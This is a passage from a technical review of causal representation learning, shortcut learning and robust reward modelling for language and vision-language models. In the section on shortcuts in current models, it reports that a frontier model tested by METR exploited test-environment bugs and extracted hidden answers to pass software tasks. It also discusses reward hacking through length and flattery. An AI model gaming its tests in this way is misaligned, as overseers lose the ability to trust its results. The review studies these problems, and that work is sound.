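Ordinary differences between environments can sometimes replace deliberate interventions. The linear case has a short proof. Suppose that X = M·H, where M is an invertible matrix, and that the hidden variables are independent in each of two environments but have different variances there. Let D₁ and D₂ be the diagonal matrices of those variances. The covariance matrices of the data are M·D₁·Mᵀ and M·D₂·Mᵀ, and multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives

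M · (D₂D₁⁻¹) · M⁻¹

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of M, and its eigenvalues are the ratios of the variances. If no two ratios are equal, the two covariance matrices determine the columns of M, and therefore the hidden variables, up to order and scale. In the example, suppose the variance of colour rises to 4 in the second environment while that of shape stays at 1. U and V then have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent and cannot be the hidden variables.

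However, the independence assumption excludes the cases that matter most for robustness. For example, if cows usually stand on grass, animal and background are correlated within each environment, so the theorem does not apply.

Paired views do not need this assumption. Suppose that two photographs show the same object under different lighting. Let c be the content, which stays the same, and let t and t′ be the two styles:

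x = M·c + N·t and x′ = M·c + N·t′

The difference between the photographs is N·(t − t′), which does not depend on the content. Suppose the columns of M and N are together linearly independent and the pairs together vary the style in every direction. Then a weighted sum of the pixels has the same value in both photographs of every pair exactly when it depends only on c. Together, these sums recover the content as a block, up to an invertible linear mixture. This holds even if content and style correlate across the dataset, as long as style changes within pairs and content does not.

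The result does not separate shape from size within the block, but a coarse graph with one nuisance variable may not require that. For instance, Veitch and colleagues' invariant predictor needs the part of the input that the nuisance does not influence, but it does not need the individual variables in that part to be identified.

Real images do not depend linearly on their causes, and recovering hidden variables in the nonlinear case requires further assumptions. Schölkopf and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms (the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis). When a finger pushes a cube, for example, many pixels change, but only two objects change position. Schölkopf and colleagues cite a proof that, in theory, such sparse changes are enough to separate hidden variables, given suitable training data. The changes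 present in the data determine which variables one can separate.

### Placing a graph over learned features

Other researchers start from a graph and ask which learned features are safe to use in a new environment. In *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024) call a representation φ(X) transportable if the graph and the training data together determine the average label for each value of φ(X) in the new environment. Whether a representation is transportable depends on the formula for φ as well as on the graph.

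In their example, X is a list of yes-or-no features that cause the label, and only the distribution of the features differs between environments. Suppose there are two features, with weights 0 and 2, and the probability of a positive label is the logistic function of their weighted sum. The weighted sum is a transportable representation because it determines the probability by itself. The number of features present is not transportable, because when only one is present, the probability is 0.50 if it is the first and 0.88 if it is the second, and either feature may be the more common one in the new environment.

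They give a procedure for deciding whether a representation is transportable under a given graph. For developers without a graph, they prove that the criterion can instead be whether the representation's relation to the label stays the same across the training environments, and they state the assumptions under which the two approaches agree. Those assumptions matter because the sum of colour and lighting in the previous section had the same relation to the label in two environments but a different one in a third.

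They also argue that causes of the label are not always the best inputs. In a simulated task from *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, which they wrote with Bellot, a classifier that uses the label's ten direct causes is wrong 20% of the time in every environment, while one that uses a single stable effect of the label is wrong 3% to 5% of the time.

The theory in both papers covers observed features, so the representation is a function of known columns. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested their 2024 procedure on synthetic data. The 2025 paper applies a graph to images, using coloured MNIST.

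Its aim is to find the highest error a classifier could have in any new environment that fits the graph and the training data. In the graph for the coloured digits, a hidden grey digit causes the label, the label influences the colour, and digit and colour together produce the image. Only the choice of colour may change between environments. The distribution in a new environment is therefore

P*(image, label) = P(label) · Σ P*(colour | label) · P(image | colour, label)

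summed over the colours, where the star marks what may change. The researchers trained a generator to draw an image from a label and a colour, which supplies the last factor. They then searched for the values of P*(colour | label) that make a given classifier fail most often.

The worst-case error was about 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for IRM, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.25 for a classifier trained on grey images. The method alternates between finding the worst environment for the current classifier and retraining the classifier on data from all the worst environments found so far. In the first environment it found, nearly every image labelled 1 was green, so the retrained classifier relied on colour. In the next, nearly every image labelled 1 was red. A classifier trained on both ignored colour and had a worst-case error of about 0.25, the best possible.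 The paper also proves that, with unlimited data, the procedure returns the classifier with the lowest worst-case error.

The researchers caution that only their method receives the graph, so the comparison with the other methods is not direct. Their method also receives the colour of every training image, which the generator needs, and it never recovers the hidden digit. The experiment therefore shows what a correct graph and a labelled nuisance can achieve together, as do the methods that use weights and penalties. Larger images would probably be harder, since Puli and colleagues' generator for Waterbirds was unsuccessful.

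*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) uses a large pretrained network instead of a generator. Its graph has one hidden variable that influences both the input and the label and whose distribution varies between environments. The method predicts in two steps. The first infers a simplified, discrete version of the hidden variable from the input, and may differ between environments. The second predicts the label from the input and the inferred value, and is the same everywhere. Both steps are simple functions of the frozen network's features. The method simulates plausible new environments by swapping the part of the features used in the first step, and trains against the worst of them. A person supplies the graph but doesn't specify what the hidden variable represents, so they can't mark a particular cause, such as the scanner, as the part that changes.

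### From simulated scenes to photographs and text

To check whether an encoder has recovered the right variables, researchers need to know their true values, which is why many experiments use drawn shapes, photographed toys and coloured digits. Studies of ordinary photographs usually have to rely on a substitute for these values. Lopez-Paz and colleagues, for example, needed boxes marking an object's position in each photograph to tell which network features belonged to the object and which to its surroundings.

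*Integrating Markov Blanket Discovery into Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* searches learned features for the label's Markov blanket, which consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Once these are known, the remaining variables add no information about the label. The blanket is a sensible target because it can include useful effects such as chest pain. But it includes effects whether or not their mechanisms are stable, so deciding which members to trust still requires a person or data from several environments.

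The theorems also assume that the data determine the hidden variables. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* requires an encoder whose outputs let a decoder reconstruct the data perfectly. This assumption fails when a scanner blurs the image or when one object hides another. Blur also breaks the similar assumption that Makar and colleagues make.

Text determines its hidden variables less often than images do. A review that says only "great book, would buy again" is compatible with many degrees of enthusiasm and many opinions of the plot, so no encoder can recover those values from the words. It is also less clear what the variables of a text are. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that even a physical object can count as one variable or several, and that it is hard to say when such descriptions support well-defined interventions. One can paint a cube red without changing its shape,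 but it may be impossible to change a review's tone without changing its content.

### Are interventions easier to get than labels?

Anyone able to supply the interventions needed for full recovery of the hidden variables could usually have labelled the nuisance variable instead. With five hidden variables, the general theorem requires ordinary data plus ten further datasets, each from a hard intervention on one variable. In a hospital, one of those variables is the disease, and no hospital can give pneumonia to randomly chosen patients. A hospital can perform other interventions, such as assigning patients to scanners at random, but it then already knows which scanner produced each image. Random assignment also removes the link between scanner and disease, so an ordinary classifier trained on those images would have no such shortcut to learn.

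Recovering the hidden variables does not remove the need for labels either. Locatello and colleagues could not tell good models from bad ones without the variables' true values, so a developer would have to label at least a test set to check whether the encoder had recovered them.

The objection is weaker for paired views, because nobody has to say what differs between the two pictures. A clinic could photograph the same eye with an old camera and a new one within a few minutes, and the pairs would show the effects of camera wear even if no one had thought to record it. But a developer can use such pairs more simply, without a graph or recovered variables, by penalizing the classifier whenever its predictions for the two pictures differ, as Xu and colleagues did with videos and their edited copies.

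Recovering the variables would be worth the extra trouble where one model has to handle many kinds of shift. A penalty on pairs protects only against the changes that the pairs contain, so the model must be retrained for each new kind of shift. Once the variables are in a table, a developer could move the selection variable to another node and derive a new predictor from the same encoder. The interventions needed to recover the variables are easiest to obtain in robotics, since a robot can push a cube, switch on a lamp or move its own camera thousands of times.

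## Large language and vision-language models

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict each word in an enormous collection of text from the words before it. This task has no single label (Y), so a property that is a nuisance for one later use can be the target of another. For example, sentiment should not affect a prediction of whether a review is helpful, but someone else may ask the same model whether the review is positive. A penalty that removed sentiment during pretraining would make the model useless for that question.

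Pretraining also rewards a model for reproducing whatever its texts repeat. Lopez-Paz (2026) points out in *Against All Likelihood* that a falsehood becomes probable if enough documents contain it, while true reports of rare events stay improbable. Nobody could list all the accidental associations in a web-sized collection, let alone label them.

Developers can therefore apply a causal graph only to a later stage with a narrower task. In prompted classification, a developer asks the finished model a question with a few possible answers. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on labelled examples, and the weights, penalties and edits described in earlier sections apply with little change. Developers can also apply a graph to a reward model, which scores answers while a language model learns from human preferences. At each stage the graph describes only that stage's data, and the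 model may still rely on other shortcuts learned in pretraining.

### Shortcuts in current models

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) measured one such shortcut in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They asked six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Each input ended with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect", and in the test set that opinion was wrong far more often than right. Without fine-tuning, the models had an average AUC of 0.113, where guessing gives 0.5, meaning they ranked a wrong solution above a correct one about 89% of the time.

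These models are much smaller than the leading ones of 2026, but strong models have a related problem. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

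Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that the model's time horizon depends heavily on how cheating attempts are scored. It is 11.3 hours if they count as failures, which is METR's standard rule, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if they are discarded. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

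A causal graph of the test would have two arrows into "passes", one from a working solution and one from access to the answers. The link between passing and solving breaks when the answers are unavailable, much as the link between birds and water breaks when the birds are on land. But nobody could have labelled access to the answers as a nuisance variable in advance, because each exploit depended on a bug in a particular environment.

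Vision-language models learn from photographs that contain common associations, such as cows on grass. Training on more data may weaken shortcuts based on these associations. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, a shortcut that failed in only 1% of examples disappeared after enough training on fresh data, and a web-sized collection contains many exceptions, such as cows on beaches. However, Lopez-Paz suggests that networks learn a simple pattern that fits most examples and memorize the exceptions. If so, more exceptions help only when there are too many to memorize.

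Testing whether a model relies on the background requires showing it the same animals on different backgrounds. Suppose a model names 95% of birds correctly on their usual background and 75% on an unusual one. If the two sets contain different photographs, part of the gap may arise because birds in unusual places, such as ducks in forests, are further away or half hidden. Editing the background of each photograph isolates the background's effect, apart from any traces the editing leaves.

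### Why reward models are prone to shortcuts

To train a language model on human preferences, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

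This stage suits a causal graph better than pretraining does, because it has a label, the preference, and some obvious nuisances, such as length, flattery and formatting. Choosing answers by their score also creates a distribution shift. Suppose the quality and length of answers vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model's score is quality plus half the length. If a developer samples 32 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its quality averages 1.85, compared with 2.07 if the score ignored length. Its length averages 0.93 standard deviations above the mean. A moderate dependence on length therefore makes the chosen answers much longer, and the reward model has to score answers unlike those the annotators compared.

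### Penalizing length and flattery

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies Veitch and colleagues' coarse graph to reward models. The graph's nodes are the nuisance Z, the text T (the prompt and the answer), the true reward R and the preference label L. The text determines the reward, and the reward influences the label. An extra arrow Z → L represents annotator bias, such as favouring long answers regardless of quality. As with helpfulness votes, the text causes the label, so a counterfactually invariant reward must have the same distribution for every value of Z.

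To enforce this, they sort answers into bins by the value of Z and add a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the objective is to minimize the average of

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

plus λ times the sum, over all pairs of bins, of the MMD between their rewards. For demographic attributes they used 60 bins, which makes 1,770 pairs to compare. They also tried a conditional variant, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. Their graph does not imply this condition. They justify it by the practical aim of getting a model to generate the preferred kind of answer.

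In one experiment they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of the pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained Llama-3 8B with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

The conditional penalty probably won because of how the researchers built the dataset. They placed the phrase according to an existing preference, so the label causes the nuisance, and in that case Veitch and colleagues' analysis requires the conditional penalty. Wang and colleagues' graph describes biased annotators, who play no part in this dataset. The prompt template states the correct answer as the user's guess, so the reply "Yes, you are right." would be true, and the test does not measure agreement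 with false claims.

Other experiments used natural nuisances, such as the length of an answer. On the Alpaca dataset of instructions and answers, a stronger penalty on length led the reward model to rank shorter answers higher. Language models trained with this reward model won more comparisons than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple length penalty.

Wang and colleagues filtered datasets of film, restaurant and shoe reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. They turned each review into a prompt to classify its sentiment, with the correct answer as the preferred response and the wrong answer as the rejected one. The table gives the accuracy of the final language models on reviews that mention a concept, averaged over three concepts per dataset.

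| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

Neither penalty helped on all three datasets, and the theory explains little of the pattern. A reward model that relied entirely on the shortcut would score "positive" at +1 and "negative" at −1 for reviews that mention food, and the reverse for reviews that do not. Every review appears once with each answer, so half of the scores would be +1 in both groups. The marginal penalty would then be zero and could not discourage the shortcut, yet accuracy on Yelp rose by 28 points. An accuracy of 70% is also low for classifying reviews as positive or negative. Unstable training of the ordinary model may account for much of the difference.

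The penalties reduced discrimination in hypothetical decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. The average bias score fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one, and GPT-4o judged general quality to be little changed. In each experiment the researchers named one kind of nuisance and assigned its value to every example, so a reward model that can no longer use length may still rely on formatting.

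### Naming what should matter

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a graph in which an answer has causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones. They don't list the spurious attributes, which are unknown and possibly very numerous. In this graph, the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes, and this relation stays the same with other annotators or other sources of answers. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, identifies the causal attributes.

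Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of training pairs. To make a causal pair, the language model rewrites an answer so that one attribute improves or worsens, for example by introducing factual errors, and the better version becomes the preferred one. To make a neutral pair, the method takes two existing answers, attaches an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, differences in length or style should not affect the score. The loss for a tie is

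−½ · [ log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁) ]

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The method keeps only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The table compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, such as comparisons that ignore the question. All three models in the table take both answers as input and predict which is better.

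| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. On the harder chat questions, RRM did better with Qwen2.5-7B (64.8% against 61.7%). Crome's advantage over an ordinary reward model grew when there were more answers to choose from. When each reward model chose the best of four answers and GPT-4 compared the choices, Crome won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9%. With 32 answers, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. This fits the calculation above, in which selection magnifies a dependence on irrelevant attributes.

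Srivastava and colleagues also tested rewordings that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. When a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B, made the training pairs, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on the reworded version, reWordBench. The ordinary model scored 80.6% and 60.0%. Crome's accuracy therefore fell by about 17 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary model, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained.

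Srivastava and colleagues prove that, for an idealized reward with yes-or-no attributes, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of causal attributes and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute does not change a spurious one. Real rewrites break this assumption, since a clearer answer may also be longer, and this is partly why they use the neutral pairs. All the versions with neutral pairs beat the version without them. Pairs with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. Pairs in which a rewrite gives the rejected answer the preferred answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style worked best on reWordBench.

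The graph explains why each kind of pair might help, but the gains could also come from training on text that a larger model wrote. Srivastava and colleagues argue against this because they also saw gains when Gemma-3-27B wrote the text, but that model is still three times the size of the largest reward model they trained. A cleaner test would have the same language model produce the same number of rewrites without a list of causal attributes.

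*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also strengthens the useful path in a graph. It measures how well the prompt can be predicted from the response and uses this measure to train the reward model to give higher scores to answers that address the prompt. This improved results on RewardBench by 3.6% over an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model. An answer can address the question and still be wrong, so the measure can guard against padding and digression better than against errors.

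### Removing a shortcut at prediction time

Users who cannot retrain a model can edit its inputs instead. Matton and colleagues assume the anticausal graph, in which the label and the nuisance both shape the text and may be associated. Given a text x, their method, counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA), has three steps:

1. An editing program or model writes a version x(z) for each value z of the nuisance and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.
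2. The language model M predicts the probability that Y = 1 for each version.
3. The method returns the weighted average Σ w(z) · M(x(z)), where the weights add up to one.

Let f\*(x) be the best prediction that ignores the nuisance. Under the assumed graph, if the model has learned the training distribution exactly, then

log-odds of M(x(z)) = log-odds of f\*(x) + log[ P(z | Y=1) / P(z | Y=0) ]

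Changing the nuisance therefore shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every text. Suppose users' opinions about solutions were right 90% of the time in training, and the content of one solution makes it 60% likely to be correct, which is odds of 1.5. Adding "I think this solution is correct" raises the odds to 13.5, so the model answers 93%. Adding the opposite opinion lowers them to 0.17, so it answers 14%. Averaging the two answers with equal weights gives 54%. The best weights are the probabilities of the two opinions given the content (0.58 and 0.42), which give exactly 60%.

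Equal weights make predictions too cautious but don't change the ranking of the cases, because the average rises whenever the probability from the content rises. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights therefore give the same AUC as the best predictor. To improve calibration, they estimate the best weights from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. This works only if the model's text probabilities and its classifications reflect the same training data, and if the edited texts differ only in the nuisance.

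Their final procedure, Select-CTTA, uses unlabelled test cases to choose between the two kinds of weights. It uses equal weights if the shortcut is weak, if one nuisance value gets most of the weight in nearly every case, or if the text probabilities and the classifications imply different links between nuisance and label.

They tested this on the mathematics task and on biographies of attorneys and paralegals, where the nuisance was gender. They fine-tuned some models on data in which a nuisance value accompanied one label 95% of the time and the other label 5% of the time. The test data reversed this link. The table gives average AUC for models without fine-tuning and for models fine-tuned only to predict the label.

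| Model and method | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no edits | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| No fine-tuning, out-of-context prompting | 0.552 | 0.777 |
| No fine-tuning, Select-CTTA | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuned with the shortcut, no edits | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuned with the shortcut, Select-CTTA | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data, no edits | 0.791 | 0.945 |

As Matton and colleagues describe it, out-of-context prompting, an earlier method by Cotta and Maddison (2024), replaces the nuisance with randomly chosen values and combines the resulting predictions, much like CTTA with equal weights. The same language model writes the edits and makes the predictions. The editing prompt also asks it to preserve another variable, which in the anticausal setting is the label the model predicted. If the shortcut caused a wrong prediction, the edit may carry that error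 into the new text. This could partly explain why the method scored lower than CTTA on mathematics, though CTTA also used exact, rule-based edits there.

The edits nearly matched balanced training on occupations but not on mathematics. A score of 0.609 also means that, once the opinion no longer misleads them, the models without fine-tuning are not much better than chance at grading solutions. Deleting the opinion did as well as Select-CTTA for ranking (0.619) but gave much less well calibrated predictions. Deletion works only when the nuisance can be removed cleanly, and it is harder to remove gender from a biography than an opinion from the end of a prompt.

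CTTA requires knowing the nuisance and its possible values, and it multiplies the number of model calls by the number of values. Matton and colleagues tested it only on text. For a vision-language model, an image editor would have to replace the background of each photograph, and the possible backgrounds are too varied to list. A developer could choose a few, such as water, forest and snow, but this would have the same limits as editing training data.

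### Asking a language model for the graph

If people struggle to draw causal graphs correctly, a language model trained on the scientific literature might do it instead. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked six models about the Asia network, a standard textbook graph with eight variables covering smoking, travel, lung disease and symptoms. For each pair of variables, they asked in separate prompts how likely a direct causal link was and how likely its absence was. They treated inconsistent or borderline answers as "uncertain".

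Most models predicted too many links. Several of the weaker ones included a direct arrow from smoking to shortness of breath, although smoking acts through intermediate diseases. Giving the models variable descriptions with causal hints, instead of names alone, raised GPT-4.1-mini's F1 score from 0.293 to 0.842 and GPT-4.1's from 0.706 to 0.824. GPT-5.2 scored close to 1.00.

GPT-5.2's result is weak evidence that it could draw a graph for a new problem. The Asia network has been a benchmark for decades, so a model may recall it, and the richest descriptions revealed part of the graph. For the methods in this report, extra arrows are at least less dangerous than missing or reversed ones. A graph with an extra arrow implies fewer independences, so a predictor derived from it may discard useful information but stays stable. A missing or reversed arrow can make the stability guarantee false.

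Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, study a different task, in which a model must infer causal relations from a list of correlations. On one benchmark, GPT-4 scored a macro-F1 of 29.1 out of 100 without training examples. Roy and Parbhoo offer a theorem to explain such failures. They treat a fine-tuned or prompted model as a predictor that combines fixed features with weights of limited size. If the texts for two candidate answers have almost the same features, their scores cannot differ by much. They estimate that the largest possible gap between the scores is inversely proportional to the number of variables, so it is a quarter as large with 24 variables as with six.

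The theorem applies only while training barely changes the model's features. Some fine-tuned models score well on the same benchmark (92.0 for LLaMA-7B), but earlier work found that such models fail when the variable names change.

Roy and Parbhoo propose to ask the model narrower questions, such as whether V₃ would change if someone set V₁, and to let a separate program update the probability of each candidate graph. If the model answers wrongly with probability η, they claim that

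log n / log( (1 − η) / η )

questions, rounded up, are enough to choose among n graphs with high probability. As η approaches zero, the formula gives one question for any number of graphs. A single yes-or-no answer can only divide the candidates into two groups, so the bound can hold only if every wrong graph predicts the opposite answer from the right one.

Roy and Parbhoo's main example uses the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, which imply the same independences and so can't be told apart from correlations. A correct answer about the effect of setting V₁ would have to come from knowledge of what the variables are. They report that their method beats fine-tuning by an average of 24% on larger graphs, but every correct answer in that benchmark is "no", so always answering "no" would give a perfect score.

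Neither study tested the judgements that a coarse graph requires: whether the label causes the text, whether selection or a common cause links the label to the nuisance, and which mechanisms differ between environments. A hospital's staff may know that one clinic leaves the lights on for patients with poor sight, but a language model has this information only if someone wrote it down.

Language models seem more useful for labelling and editing nuisances once a person has named them. In the occupation task, Claude Opus changed the gender in biographies well enough for CTTA to match balanced training. Model quality matters, since Crome's accuracy on RewardBench was 87.8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 85.2% with Gemma-3-27B. A developer should still check a sample by hand for labelling errors that depend on the text.

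### Is a causal graph necessary?

Binkyte and colleagues argue that trustworthy AI, including large pretrained models, needs causal reasoning. They describe robustness, fairness and privacy as requirements that a model's behaviour stay the same under certain changes. For robustness, the change is in the environment. For fairness, it is in a protected attribute such as sex, and for privacy, it is the addition or removal of one person's data. Trade-offs arise when one goal requires the model to stay the same under a change and another requires it to respond to that change.

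A medical model should not treat women worse than men, but it should take account of diseases whose risk depends on sex. Requiring the same predictions for both sexes would discard that information. A causal graph lets a developer block the direct path from sex to the decision and keep the path through disease risk. Binkyte and colleagues mention Google's Gemini as an example of a careless fairness intervention, because efforts to increase diversity led to historically inaccurate outputs.

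Binkyte and colleagues concede that statistical methods can suffice for a single goal with a limited set of changes, which describes most of the experiments in this report. Their case for graphs is strongest when a model must meet several demands at once. But in a large model, the causal paths lie inside embeddings and attention patterns and have no labelled nodes. They suggest imposing causal constraints indirectly, for example through edited training data, but someone must still decide which paths are legitimate. Their evidence consists of case studies from the literature and a small simulation.

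Lopez-Paz wants to judge statements by their invariance rather than start from a graph. He considers a statement true if it holds under changes of perspective, source and circumstances. He gives the example of a transformer trained to add two three-digit binary numbers, which can reach zero training error and still fail on four digits because nothing in training required it to learn the rule for carrying. He also sketches how to test a language model's statements for invariance when it generates them.

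Testing a model's statements across contexts requires choosing the changes under which a true statement should still hold, instead of choosing a graph. Lopez-Paz acknowledges this connection, quoting philosophers for whom identifying the relevant features of a problem amounts to defining its admissible transformations. For example, a model should name the same capital for a country no matter who asks, but its answer about the president should depend on the year. A falsehood that appears in every kind of source would also pass the test, since the model would repeat it in every context. Still, this approach suits pretraining better than a graph does, because nobody has to name one label or divide all language into causes and effects.

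Training for invariance can also teach a model to ignore too much. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) studied small networks that find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all its points. Attaching new material through a single edge never changes which original edges belong to the tree, but attaching it through two edges can, and an exact algorithm confirms when it does. They trained networks to keep their answers when new material was attached through a single edge.

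The share of cases in which the networks wrongly changed an answer fell from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, and accuracy on unedited graphs hardly changed. But the networks' response rate to two-edge attachments that did change the correct answer fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. A test that changed the weight of an existing edge did not reveal this loss, because the response rate there stayed near 99.5%. Running the original network separately on each independent block of the graph removed the errors and kept the response. The same check would be useful for reward models, although the networks tested here are not language models. For example, a reward model trained to ignore length should still lower its score when someone lengthens an answer with false claims.

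Binkyte and colleagues also cite Richens and Everitt's (2024) theorem that, under certain conditions, agents that are robust across environments must have learned a causal model. A small example shows why. Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 and an agent bets on Y. X is 1 half the time, and Y is 1 with probability 0.9 when X is 1 and 0.3 when X is 0, so Y is 1 with probability 0.6 overall. Then someone sets X to 0 everywhere. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is 1 drops to 0.3 and the agent should bet on 0. If Y causes X, the probability stays at 0.6 and the agent should still bet on 1.

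An agent that bets correctly after this change in either world must in effect distinguish the two directions, and an observer can infer the direction from its bets. The bets also give information about probabilities. If X causes Y and someone sets X to 0 in a share q of cases and to 1 in the rest, the best bet switches when 0.3q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.5, at q = 2/3. By recording where an agent switches under many such changes, an observer can write equations for the probabilities in its environment.

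The theorem applies only to agents that are robust to a wide range of interventions. A bird classifier that ignores the background is robust to any change in backgrounds without a model of why ducks are usually on water. Current language models are far from the required robustness, as the grading results show, so the theorem does not imply that they contain a causal model. It also does not imply that giving a model a hand-drawn graph will make it robust, because it assumes the agent is already robust. Such an agent could have learned its causal model from varied experience, and the variables in that model need not match the ones a person would draw.
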